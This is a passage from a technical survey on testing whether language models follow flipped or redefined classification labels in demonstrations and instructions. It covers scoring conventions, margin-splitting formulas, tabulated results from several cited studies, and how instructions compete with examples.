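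The choice of which label replaces which can affect the result, since calling a lukewarm review "positive" contradicts the words less than calling a hostile one "positive" does. Mishra and colleagues saw results vary in this way when they swapped the written definitions of categories instead of the labels on demonstrations. Over ten random rearrangements of a 12-category scheme for political violence, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 12.9 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so a single rearrangement could easily have given about 6 or 19 percent. A tester with three classes can run both of the rearrangements that change every label, and one with more classes should sample several.

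Mishra and colleagues also used a simpler design for demonstrations. They swapped one frequent pair of labels, such as "protest" and "rally", left the others unchanged, and counted how many predictions switched from one label in the pair to the other.

With only two classes, a model can comply by classifying the review as usual and then writing the opposite word. Rotating the labels among three classes removes this shortcut, because no label has an opposite and the model has to learn each pairing. It also separates a model that has learned the new mapping from one that is confused, because answers can be sorted into more groups: the label the demonstrations give to the class, the ordinary label, another allowed label, and invalid answers.

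### The same answers can score 0 or 100 percent

Each test item has a true label, $y$, and the flipped demonstrations give its class a different label, $\phi(y)$. In March 2023, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues flipped only the demonstrations and compared each answer with $y$, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly scored 0 percent. In May, Wei and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, also flipped the test labels and compared each answer with $\phi(y)$, so the same behavior scored 100 percent. Both papers call the result accuracy. Later, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) kept the true test labels, while Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) flipped them in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*.

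Converting between the conventions takes more than subtracting from 100. For two classes,

$$a_{\text{true}} + a_{\text{shown}} + i = 100,$$

where $a_{\text{true}}$ is the percentage of answers equal to $y$, $a_{\text{shown}}$ the percentage equal to $\phi(y)$, and $i$ the percentage of invalid answers. Suppose a model gives the true label for 30 reviews out of 100, the demonstrated label for 30, and something invalid for the other 40. It scores 30 percent under either convention. Someone used to the March convention would take this as good evidence of following, and someone used to the May convention would take it as failure. In an appendix to the March paper, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues warn that small models did sometimes answer outside the label set, for instance by answering a question that they were supposed to compare with another.

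The limits of 0 and 100 percent also assume a model that never misjudges a review. One that classifies 90 percent correctly with normal labels, and then follows the flipped mapping without exception, gives the true label for the 10 percent it misjudged. A fairer measure compares the drop with the largest drop that following could produce. With $a_N$ for accuracy under normal demonstrations and $a_F$ for accuracy under flipped ones, both scored on the true labels,

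$$f = \frac{a_N - a_F}{2a_N - 100}.$$

This is 0 if flipping changes nothing and 1 if the model reverses every answer. It needs an $a_N$ well above 50 percent and few invalid answers.

### What the March 2023 study found

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3, the instruction-tuned InstructGPT models, the code-trained Codex models, PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. They gave the models 16 demonstrations per class and tested them on 100 items per dataset. In two-class tasks, such as classifying sentiment and detecting duplicate questions or hate speech, they raised the share of demonstrations with flipped labels from 0 to 100 percent.

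Scores in the middle of that range are easy to misread. With a quarter of the labels flipped, three demonstrations in four still show the normal mapping, so a perfect learner would still answer normally. A falling score at that point shows that the flipped examples disturb the model, not that the model follows them. With half of them flipped, the labels are random. Only a score below 50 percent with more than half the labels flipped suggests that the model has adopted the new mapping.

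The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3 percent with no flipped labels to 22.5 percent with all of them flipped. That gives $f = 67.8/80.6 = 0.84$, if invalid answers were rare. The accuracy of small models barely changed and often stayed at or above chance. The team concluded that the ability to override the meaning of words emerges as models get larger.

That conclusion is partly circular, because the team classed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a "small" model for behaving like one. Its accuracy fell only to about guessing level. The sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models were not public. The clean comparison is between the three PaLM models, which differed in size but had the same training data. Small models also followed flipped labels when sorting sentences into subjective and objective, and the team could not explain why. Perhaps "subjective"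 and "objective" are less firmly tied to their classes than "positive" and "negative" are, so the models had a weaker prior to overcome.

Instruction tuning made PaLM less likely to follow flipped labels. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 percent, while no Flan-PaLM model did worse than guessing, and each stayed above its base version on every dataset. But text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, and it readily followed flipped labels. The kind of instruction tuning may therefore matter as much as whether a model was tuned at all.

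For comparison, the same team replaced the label words with "Foo" and "Bar", which lowered accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On RTE, an inference dataset, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and did well only at 540 billion. On RTE and a hate speech dataset, code-davinci-002 scored above 80 percent, while two weaker Codex models scored at chance. On easier tasks, such as film-review sentiment, many small models also scored above chance.

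Instruction tuning improved the learning of arbitrary labels, with Flan-PaLM-8B beating PaLM-8B by 9.6 points. It also made the model less likely to follow flipped labels. Testing only one kind of label would have shown only one of these effects.

Rescoring the flipped condition on the labels shown in the examples makes it directly comparable with the condition that uses "Foo" and "Bar" as labels. Accuracy was nearly always higher with "Foo" and "Bar", by as much as 74 points for text-curie-001, a medium-sized model, on film reviews. Flipped pairs contain as much information about the classes as pairs with symbols, so a gap that large has to come from the label words.

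The team ran two more experiments on what the models learned from arbitrary labels. When they replaced every word in the inputs with another word, even the largest models' accuracy fell to the level of guessing on almost all datasets, so success with "Foo" and "Bar" had depended on understanding the text. They also asked models to classify lists of numbers by a hidden linear rule, a task in which word meanings couldn't help. With lists of 16 numbers, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by at most 9, but size made little difference among the PaLM models.

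### Does following depend on scale?

A few months later, Kossen and colleagues reported that their results did not support the claim that small models leave their predictions unchanged when the labels are flipped. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with 7 billion parameters or more, and scored predictions against the flipped labels. They filled the models' input windows with demonstrations instead of stopping at 16 per class. Accuracy rose significantly above guessing across models and tasks.

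Kossen and colleagues did find a lasting effect of the label words. Predictions on flipped labels levelled off at a higher entropy than predictions on normal ones, so the models spread their probability more evenly over the labels. The gap did not shrink reliably with model size. On film reviews it fell from 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to 0.17 for the 70-billion one, but on news topics it grew from 0.75 to 1.00. They took the levelling-off as a sign that more demonstrations would not close the gap, though they could not test this because the input windows of 2023 were too short.

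They also showed a model equal numbers of normal and flipped demonstrations, with either all the normal ones or all the flipped ones first. The model's predictions leaned towards whichever mapping came last. When only some labels are flipped, the flipped demonstrations should therefore go in random positions.

The 2024 follow-up, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, supports the March study's comparison between model sizes. Larger models again reacted more strongly to flipped labels than smaller ones, with and without instruction tuning. The tests used 16 demonstrations, 1,000 test prompts per dataset and five random seeds. The paper describes the stronger reaction as greater sensitivity to noise, a less favourable interpretation of the same behaviour.

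The idea that models below a certain size cannot follow flipped labels has not held up. The number of demonstrations also matters. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues studied prompts with hundreds of demonstrations. Liu cites that work as showing that many demonstrations can overcome biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models struggle even with that many.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used Agarwal and colleagues' task, in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" rotate among sentences from financial news. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which came to use the rotated labels but needed substantially more examples to do so than to adopt a persona in their other experiments.

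Their account of why is simple enough to use when planning a test. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, the ordinary mapping and the new one. If $b$ is the log odds of the new mapping before any demonstrations, then after $N$ demonstrations

$$\log \frac{P(\text{new} \mid N)}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid N)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much a demonstration counts and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, makes later ones count for less. The model is evenly balanced at

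$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With invented values $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a prior of $b = -4$ takes 16 demonstrations to cancel and a prior of $b = -8$ takes 64, so doubling the prior quadruples the demonstrations needed. The probability of following the demonstrations also rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. A test with eight demonstrations may therefore stop before the steep part, and the tester may conclude that the model cannot follow them when it only needed more. The full model, which also covers direct changes to the network's activations, predicted held-out probabilities on the rotated labels with a correlation of 0.96.

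The evidence from even smaller models is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues tested seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and several that do without the usual attention mechanism in some or all layers. They reported that all seven learned flipped labels in context, but they measured the gain over prompts with no demonstrations. Without demonstrations, a model gives ordinary answers, so one that is 70 percent accurate on a two-class task scores about 30 percent on flipped labels. Demonstrations that reduced it to guessing would raise that score by 20 points without teaching it the flipped labels. The gains therefore show that the demonstrations had an effect, but the scores would have to exceed chance to show that the models learned the mapping.

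*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also swapped "yes" and "no", in a task of judging whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuning did much better. "Yes" and "no" may be an especially hard pair to swap, since few words are tied more firmly to their usual meanings.

### What 50 percent can mean

With two balanced classes, a score of 50 percent on flipped prompts is the same under both conventions. It is also the least informative score, because the model may have guessed, given one answer throughout, or followed the demonstrations on half the items and the words on the rest. The measure $f$ does not help tell these apart, because it equals 0.5 for any model that guesses.

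Comparing each answer with the model's zero-shot answer, the one it gives with no demonstrations, narrows this down, because the zero-shot answer shows how the model classifies the review on its own. If a model with 70 percent zero-shot accuracy reverses every answer, it agrees with its zero-shot answers 0 percent of the time, which shows that it followed the flipped labels completely. Its score on the true labels would be 30 percent, which taken alone looks like weak following.

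In the middle, even this agreement is 50 percent for all three kinds of model. The tester then needs a second run with a different set of flipped demonstrations. The table gives the expected percentages for models that classify reviews well without demonstrations and label half of them positive.

| With flipped demonstrations, the model | True label | Same as zero-shot | Same in both runs | Answers "positive" |
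|---|---|---|---|---|
| guesses afresh each time | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| always answers "positive" | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| follows on the same half of the reviews each time | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Real models fall between these rows. If $p$ is the probability that a model follows the demonstrations on a given item, and $p$ averages one half over the items, then two independent runs agree on a share $0.5 + 2\,\text{Var}(p)$ of them. If agreement is well above one half and the model doesn't prefer one label, then something about the reviews affects whether it follows the demonstrations. Comparing the reviews on which it followed them with the rest may help identify what that is. The model probably keeps to the labels' usual meanings on reviews with an obvious verdict and follows the demonstrations on vaguer ones.

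In a two-class test, reporting how often the model's answers match the mapping shown in the examples adds little, because every valid answer that doesn't match the true label must match that mapping. With three or more classes, a valid answer can match neither, so this rate is worth reporting separately.

### A measure that could only be zero

Krishna Kumar's experiment shows what can go wrong with agreement measures. Krishna Kumar tested eight models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight classification tasks. Every prompt had an ordinary instruction and up to eight demonstrations, and the study repeated the runs with five random draws of demonstrations. The main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero for every model, so Krishna Kumar concluded that few-shot prompts cannot override the meaning of label words at these sizes.

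In the paper's formula, the override rate is the probability that an answer $\hat y$ equals both the true label and the label shown by the flipped demonstrations:

$$P\big(\hat y = y \ \text{ and } \ \hat y = \phi(y)\big).$$

But flipping means that $\phi(y)$ is a different label from $y$, and one answer cannot equal both. The rate is therefore zero by definition, whether a model follows the flipped labels perfectly or ignores them. The paper also describes the measure in words, as correctness under the flipped meanings. That would have been a sensible thing to count, and the paper reports it separately as prompt alignment.

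The table shows those separate figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight demonstrations, as percentages of the valid answers. The last column gives the remaining percentage.

| Dataset | Classes | Normal labels: true label | Flipped labels: true label | Flipped labels: demonstrated label | Flipped labels: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0 |
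| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 0 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 2 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 |
| MNLI (inference) | 3 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| SNLI (inference) | 3 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 | 35.3 |

On SST-2, 52.6 percent of the answers matched the flipped mapping, far from the zero on the headline measure. This middling result is again ambiguous, because the published figures do not show whether the model was guessing or followed the flipped labels on half the reviews. Comparing the answers to the same review across the five draws of demonstrations could settle this.

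The tasks with more classes give clearer results, which support a weaker form of Krishna Kumar's conclusion. On AG News, flipping the labels cut accuracy by about 42 points, but only 20.8 percent of the answers matched the new mapping, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The match was also below chance on both inference tasks. So the flipped demonstrations moved the model away from its usual answers but did not get it to follow the new mapping.

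On QQP, the model got only 40.6 percent of the question pairs right without demonstrations, but 71.6 percent right after demonstrations with flipped labels, presumably because the examples helped with something other than the mapping. On such a task, the answers under normal demonstrations are a better reference than the zero-shot ones.

On the sentiment tasks, one flipped demonstration lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. The effect was still growing when the experiment stopped at eight, so these results don't show the limit of what few-shot prompts can do. Bigelow and colleagues used the same Llama model as their main model, with many more demonstrations.

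### Splitting the margin

Label probabilities can resolve much of the ambiguity at 50 percent. An item's margin is the natural log-probability of the true label minus that of the other label, measured in nats. A margin of 3 nats means that the true label is about 20 times as probable as the other. The tester runs each item twice with the same demonstrations in the same order, once with normal labels and once with flipped ones.

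Suppose the words contribute $W$ to the margin and the demonstrated mapping contributes $D$. Both favour the true label when the labels are normal. After flipping, the mapping counts against it:

$$m_{\text{normal}} = W + D, \qquad m_{\text{flipped}} = W - D.$$

Solving for the two parts gives

$$D = \frac{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{flipped}}}{2}, \qquad W = \frac{m_{\text{normal}} + m_{\text{flipped}}}{2}.$$

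The part that follows the demonstrations is half the difference, and the part that follows word meaning is half the sum. Here are four invented models.

| Model | Normal margin | Flipped margin | Demonstrations, $D$ | Word meaning, $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the examples | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mostly follows the words | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Strong pull both ways | 6.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
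| Hardly any pull | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last two models could both score 50 percent on flipped prompts, one because two strong influences roughly balance and the other because it is close to guessing. The split distinguishes them, whereas accuracy on the flipped prompts cannot.

The arithmetic always produces two numbers, even if the model doesn't contain two separate influences. $W$ includes everything that favours the true label in both prompts, including an instruction if there is one. A general preference for "positive" raises the margin on good reviews and lowers it on bad ones, so it cancels in the average over a balanced test set but not on single items. The split also assumes that flipping leaves the strength of both influences unchanged, which may be false if contradictory examples make a model less certain of everything. A few items with extreme margins can dominate an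 average, so the tester should also report the share of items with a negative flipped margin.

### Where the two parts arise

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) makes this split on real models and traces the parts inside them. It scores every prompt on the label that the demonstrations support, not on the true label, so a positive margin on a flipped prompt means that the model prefers the demonstrated label. With this scoring, the demonstrations count in favour in both prompts, while the word meaning counts in favour in the normal prompt and against in the flipped one. Half the sum of the two margins is therefore the part that follows the demonstrations, $R$, and half the difference is the part that follows the words, $P$. The formulas above use the sum and difference the other way round, but $R$ is the same quantity as $D$, and $P$ is the same as $W$.

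The experiments used base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2 families. Each prompt had twelve demonstrations and no instruction. The tasks were to tell sentences about animals from sentences about food, English from Spanish, questions from statements, and good experiences from bad ones. Each prompt came in four versions, with symbols, rare words, the ordinary class names, or the class names swapped as labels. In all three models, $R$ was about 2.7 to 2.9 nats and $P$ was about 2.2 to 2.7, so the two nearly cancelled on flipped prompts.

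With arbitrary labels, the models look up answers in the prompt. Attention heads in the middle layers copy the class of each demonstration sentence to the position of its label. Heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels that match. To test whether the heads they had found were sufficient, Gao and Gao left the outputs of those heads unchanged at the final position and replaced the output of every other head at that position with its output on a similar prompt or its average output over such prompts.

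For the ordinary class names, the heads found with arbitrary labels kept only a quarter to a half of $R$. The rest came from more heads of the same kinds. After Gao and Gao added these, the resulting set of 189 heads in Qwen3-4B kept $R$ within 0.16 nats of its original 2.87, while a random set of the same size kept none of it. The corresponding sets in Llama and SmolLM3 kept 86 and 81 percent of $R$.

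This is good evidence that the part following the demonstrations comes from the lookup. The evidence on word meaning is less specific. Gao and Gao place it outside these heads, partly because of an experiment on the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Removing most of these layers lowered the whole margin by 3.8 nats with ordinary label words and by 1.1 with symbols. That fits a word prior stored in those layers, but some of the 3.8 nats may belong to $R$. They also found that some heads suppress the word prior, since removing the late heads outside their set raised $P$ by about 2 nats in all three models.

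The label effect in the four-cell design includes more than word meaning. In these results, Qwen3-4B's average margin was 5.40 nats with ordinary class names and 1.62 with symbols, a difference of 3.78, but $P$ accounts for only 2.52 nats of it. The remaining third arises because the demonstrations have a larger effect when the labels are real words, with an $R$ of 2.87 against 1.62 for symbols. Gao and Gao's explanation is that many more heads can copy a word like "animal" than an arbitrary token.

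They also repeated the test on four sizes of Qwen3 base model, which is directly relevant to the 2023 claims. The figures are average margins in nats, scored on the demonstrated label.

| Size | Normal labels | Flipped labels | Demonstrations, $R$ | Word meaning, $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
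| 8B | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Larger models in this family follow the demonstrated labels more, with no threshold in size. The word prior also gets stronger, as one would expect of a model that knows its language better, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster. Even in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the demonstrations move the answer by about as much as the words do, which its flipped margin of −0.03 does not show on its own. The 8-billion-parameter model leans clearly towards the demonstrated labels after only twelve examples, at a fraction of the size of the models that did so in the March 2023 study.

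Gao and Gao point out that the combined effect of the heads that suppress word meaning grows with each step up in model size, from 1.7 to 4.0 nats, and suggest that this helps large models follow flipped labels. But the combined effect of the reader heads also grows at every step, and four models from one family aren't enough to tell which matters more.

Their comparison of Qwen3-4B with its instruction-tuned version does not reproduce the drop in following flipped labels from PaLM to Flan-PaLM. Both parts of the margin grew about two and a half times, $R$ to 7.30 and $P$ to 6.75. The word prior, $P$, grew by a slightly larger factor, but the average margin on flipped prompts still rose from 0.35 to 0.55 nats in favour of the demonstrated label. In this pair, instruction tuning strengthened both influences and barely changed the balance between them.

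## Setting the instruction against the examples

The flipped film-review prompt has no instruction. Adding one brings in a third influence, and its effect depends on what it tells the model to do. "Classify the sentiment as positive or negative" uses the label words in their ordinary meaning, so it contradicts flipped demonstrations. "Answer negative when the review is positive" redefines the labels, so it agrees with them. (The misleading templates of Webson and Pavlick named the wrong task. A redefining instruction names the right task and changes only the answer words.)

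### One item with and without an instruction

The prompt without an instruction is the flipped one shown earlier. With an ordinary instruction, it becomes:

```
Answer positive if the reviewer liked the film and negative if not.

Warm, funny and over too soon.      ->  negative
The plot never wakes up.            ->  positive
We laughed all the way home.        ->  negative
Two dull hours in a cold cinema.    ->  positive
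I would see it again tomorrow.      ->
```

With a redefining instruction:

```
Answer negative if the reviewer liked the film and positive if not.

Warm, funny and over too soon.      ->  negative
The plot never wakes up.            ->  positive
We laughed all the way home.        ->  negative
Two dull hours in a cold cinema.    ->  positive
I would see it again tomorrow.      ->
```

The two instructions contain the same words and differ only in the positions of "positive" and "negative". The four-cell instruction, "Decide what each reviewer thought of the film", would not work as the ordinary instruction here. It names the task but doesn't specify which word to use, so it hardly conflicts with flipped demonstrations.

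The full grid also includes the same three prompts with normal demonstrations. The table shows what three idealised models would answer for the last review.

| Demonstrations | Instruction | Led by words | Led by demonstrations | Led by the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | positive | positive | no prediction |
| Normal | Ordinary | positive | positive | positive |
| Normal | Redefining | positive | positive | negative |
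| Flipped | None | positive | negative | no prediction |
| Flipped | Ordinary | positive | negative | positive |
| Flipped | Redefining | positive | negative | negative |

In three of these prompts, one influence conflicts with the other two. Normal demonstrations with a redefining instruction isolate the instruction, flipped demonstrations with an ordinary instruction isolate the demonstrations, and flipped demonstrations with a redefining instruction isolate the label words.

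It is tempting to run only the flipped half, since the three models already give different pairs of answers there. But real models mix the influences, and the flipped half can then mislead. Suppose that, in the margin for the true label, the words contribute $W$, the demonstrations $D$ and the instruction $I$:

$$m = W + sD + tI,$$

where $s$ is 1 for normal demonstrations and −1 for flipped ones, and $t$ is 1 for an ordinary instruction, −1 for a redefining one and 0 for none. Take a model with $W = 2$, $D = 1.5$ and $I = 1$. On the flipped prompts its margin is 1.5 with the ordinary instruction and −0.5 with the redefining one, so it answers "positive" and then "negative", just like a model led by the instruction. Yet the instruction is the weakest of its three influences. It decides the answer only because the other two nearly cancel. With normal demonstrations and the redefining instruction,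 the margin is 2.5 and the model ignores the redefinition.

The four margins with an instruction also test the formula. If the influences add up, the margins for normal-ordinary and flipped-redefining have the same sum as the other two. In this example, both sums are 4. The prompts without an instruction are still necessary because a redefining instruction may be weaker than an ordinary one, and comparing each with the prompts that have none measures their strengths separately.

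### Published tests of different conflicts

The flipped-label prompts printed in Wei and colleagues' May 2023 symbol-tuning paper have no instruction, so the scores measure whether a model follows the demonstrations or the usual meanings of the label words. Krishna Kumar's prompts always included an ordinary instruction, so the demonstrations had to outweigh both the label words and the instruction. A model could therefore follow flipped labels in the first test and ignore them in the second without being inconsistent.

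Models follow flipped labels only weakly, which Krishna Kumar attributes to the meaning of the label words. Some of the effect may instead come from models following the instruction, and the published scores can't separate the two causes. Rerunning the same prompts without the instruction would show how much it contributed.

### Redefining the labels without examples

Before combining demonstrations with an instruction that redefines the labels, a tester needs to know whether the model can follow the instruction at all. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, using nine two-class datasets with 100 items each. A verbalizer is the rule that assigns an output word to each class. Their main prompts had no demonstrations. For a good film review, the instruction asked for a natural answer such as "positive" or "yes", a neutral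 one such as "foo" or "river", or an unnatural one such as "negative" or "no".

The strongest models of the time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, did almost as well with neutral label words as with natural ones. With unnatural words, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than with natural words for ChatGPT and 15.7 points lower for GPT-4. Both models averaged close to 50 percent in the hardest version, which swapped the original class names. Li and colleagues describe this result as similar to random guessing.

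The average was near 50 percent because the models followed the redefinition almost perfectly on some datasets and almost never on others, not because they were guessing. On SST-2, exchanging the label names raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 1 point and lowered GPT-4's by 5. On SICK, an inference dataset, it lowered their accuracy by 96 and 99 points, respectively. Li and colleagues suggest that inference takes more reasoning, which leaves the model less able to handle the exchange as well. Adding "Let's think step by step" helped a lot on the inference datasets, which is consistent with their explanation, but it lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on the three sentiment datasets.

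Their template may have made the task harder than necessary. It instructed the model to output "negative" if the review "is positive", so it used "positive" in its ordinary sense while redefining the labels. Writing "if the reviewer liked the film" instead avoids this.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues added four demonstrations that agreed with the exchanged names, which gives the last row of the grid. GPT-4's average rose from 58.4 to 88.4 percent, close to the 91.7 percent it scored with normal names and four demonstrations. ChatGPT's rose only from 52.1 to 56.4 percent. Li and colleagues did not run the same demonstrations without the redefining instruction, so it is unclear whether the demonstrations clarified the instruction for GPT-4 or GPT-4 learned the exchanged labels from them alone.

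*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, from July 2026, used similar instructions with the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, again without demonstrations. One of its three wordings was "Classify the sentiment of the following text, then return the opposite sentiment." The paper scores every answer against the true label, so here a high score means that the model ignored the instruction. A model that obeys but misjudges a review also ends up giving the true label. To separate these cases, the paper defines a failure rate,

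$$P(\hat y_{\text{opposite}} = y \mid \hat y_{\text{ordinary}} = y),$$

the share of items on which the model still gives the true label, among those it classified correctly under the ordinary instruction. The table has the results for film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, in percent, averaged over the three wordings.

| Model size | True label, ordinary instruction | True label, opposite instruction | Failure rate |
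|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 82.5 | 83.3 | 93.6 |
| 2B | 84.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 |
| 4B | 89.1 | 37.9 | 36.8 |
| 9B | 90.4 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| 27B | 92.0 | 14.0 | 8.6 |

The smallest model classified the reviews well but almost never reversed its answers when instructed to. For the 27-billion-parameter model, about 6 of the 14 points in the third column come from reviews that it had misclassified under the ordinary instruction, so those points don't show a failure to follow the instruction to reverse.

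The wording of the instruction mattered a lot at intermediate sizes. On a set of financial sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model gave the true label 55.5 percent of the time when told to give the opposite one. The standard deviation across the three wordings was 45.1 points, so the highest and lowest rates were at least 78 points apart. A tester who used only one wording could have concluded that the model almost always follows the instruction or that it almost never does.

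### What remains of the old meaning

A model can follow a redefinition while the old meaning still affects the probabilities it assigns to answers, and accuracy would not show this. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this effect with a method modelled on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The margin is the log-probability of "forest" minus that of "hospital", a word normally associated with "doctor". A control prompt defines a neutral word such as "class" as "forest" and compares the same two answers. The interference is the drop in margin from the control prompt to the "doctor" prompt.

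For this item, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B had a margin of 8.0 nats, compared with an average of 16.6 in the controls. The old meaning had reduced the margin by more than half, but an accuracy test would not show this because the model still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital". Wang tested 176 items in four prompt formats on 11 open models and model versions with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference was positive in all 11, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71 nats.

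Swapping "positive" and "negative" is closest to Wang's antonym items, such as "small means big". These had the least interference, averaging 1.16 nats, which still divides the odds of the defined answer by about three. Arbitrary redefinitions, such as "apple means river", averaged 3.97 nats. The groups are not exactly comparable, because the antonym prompts called for a synonym and the others for a related word.

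The same kind of control works for labels. A tester can try the instruction "Answer negative if the reviewer liked the film and positive if not" alongside "Answer foo if the reviewer liked the film and bar if not". If the model follows only the foo/bar instruction, the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative" are the likely reason it fails to follow the other.

### One sentence against an instruction

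A model that follows an instruction given alone can stop following it when something later in the prompt contradicts it. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested how little contradiction is enough to cause this. They used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. In their example, the model receives an instruction to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then completes "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". Averaged over all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59 percent and lowered that of the natural completion from 18 to 2 percent.

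Next they put a single sentence between the instruction and the test. A sentence that followed the instruction, using "letter" where "mouse" belongs, barely changed the model's preference. A sentence that used "mouse" where "letter" belongs reversed it. An ordinary sentence about a mouse, which shows only that the old word is still in use, also reversed it.

Both reversing sentences contain "mouse", the word that then became more probable, and models tend to repeat words they have just seen. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the sentences had little effect when the prompt had no redefinition. Goworek and Dubossarsky leave open how much it contributes. Repetition should matter less in a flipped-label test, because the demonstrations contain both label words equally often.

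### Many examples against an instruction

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) varied the number of examples that contradicted an instruction. Each conversation began with an instruction that covered all the user's questions, such as to answer "USA" every time. The researchers then inserted between 1 and 50 exchanges in which the assistant had answered "EU", asked one more question, and recorded whether the model obeyed the instruction or continued the pattern. They tested 13 models, using 35 sets of questions for each number of exchanges.

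With fixed answers of this kind, the models followed the instruction 27 percent of the time on average. Rates ranged from 1 percent for Qwen3 235B to 99 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 49 percent. Scores on two standard benchmarks did not significantly predict how often a model followed the instruction. When the instruction asked for a longer response, such as a translation into Russian after a pattern of French translations, the average was 43 percent.

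To find out why longer responses helped, Camassa and Shiller added a task in which three of the models had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while all the inserted answers were "economics". This task requires reading the question, yet the results resembled those for fixed answers. Writing varied sentences on a set topic, which doesn't require reading the question, was at least as robust as the longer tasks. They concluded that varied output, rather than engagement with the question, helps models keep following the instruction. The two Llama 70B models were exceptions to the broader pattern, obeying more often with fixed answers than with longer tasks.

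These results suggest that instructions are vulnerable in few-shot classification, because its answers are one word long. But every example in the classification task had the same label, so a model could continue "economics" without learning any mapping, much as Liu's models repeated "cat" after eight "cat" labels. Flipped demonstrations alternate between two labels, and a model has to link those labels to the inputs before it can follow them. How quickly a model switched to "economics" is therefore a poor guide to how many flipped demonstrations would override an instruction.

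The content of the instruction also mattered. Models followed the instruction "I love being helpful" against a pattern of "I hate being helpful" 32 percent of the time, and the reverse instruction 18 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions that fitted its training more often than those that didn't, by an average of 81 percentage points. By analogy, models should switch from an instruction that redefines the labels to normal demonstrations sooner than they switch from an ordinary instruction to flipped demonstrations, because the usual meanings of the label words support the ordinary instruction. Comparing those two cells of the grid would test this.

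Models followed the instruction more often when they reasoned before answering, but still not always. Reasoning raised the rate from 2 to 68 percent for Hermes-4 70B on fixed answers, and from 57 to 92 percent for GPT-5.2 on the longer tasks. In one Hermes trace, the model identified the conflict and concluded that the response should be "USA", but then wrote "EU".

Position may also have affected the results, because the instruction in these conversations always came first and the examples followed in later messages. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied conflicts between two instructions in 14 open models. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first one 72 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. When they were in separate messages, the models followed the first one only 23 to 63 percent of the time. Results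 from a chat with one example per turn may therefore not apply to a few-shot prompt in a single message, and a tester should keep the layout the same in every cell of the grid.

### When examples should outweigh an unfamiliar instruction

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (October 2026) offers a theory of when this happens, treating the instruction and the demonstrations as evidence about a hidden task. An instruction is unsupported for a task if training never paired the two. For example, an Indian English speaker who writes "please revert with the numbers" means "reply", but a model trained on code has mostly seen "revert" used to mean "undo".

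Let $t^*$ be the task that the demonstrations show and $t$ a competing task. With one instruction $i$ and $N$ demonstrations, and leaving aside the new input, the log odds of the right task are

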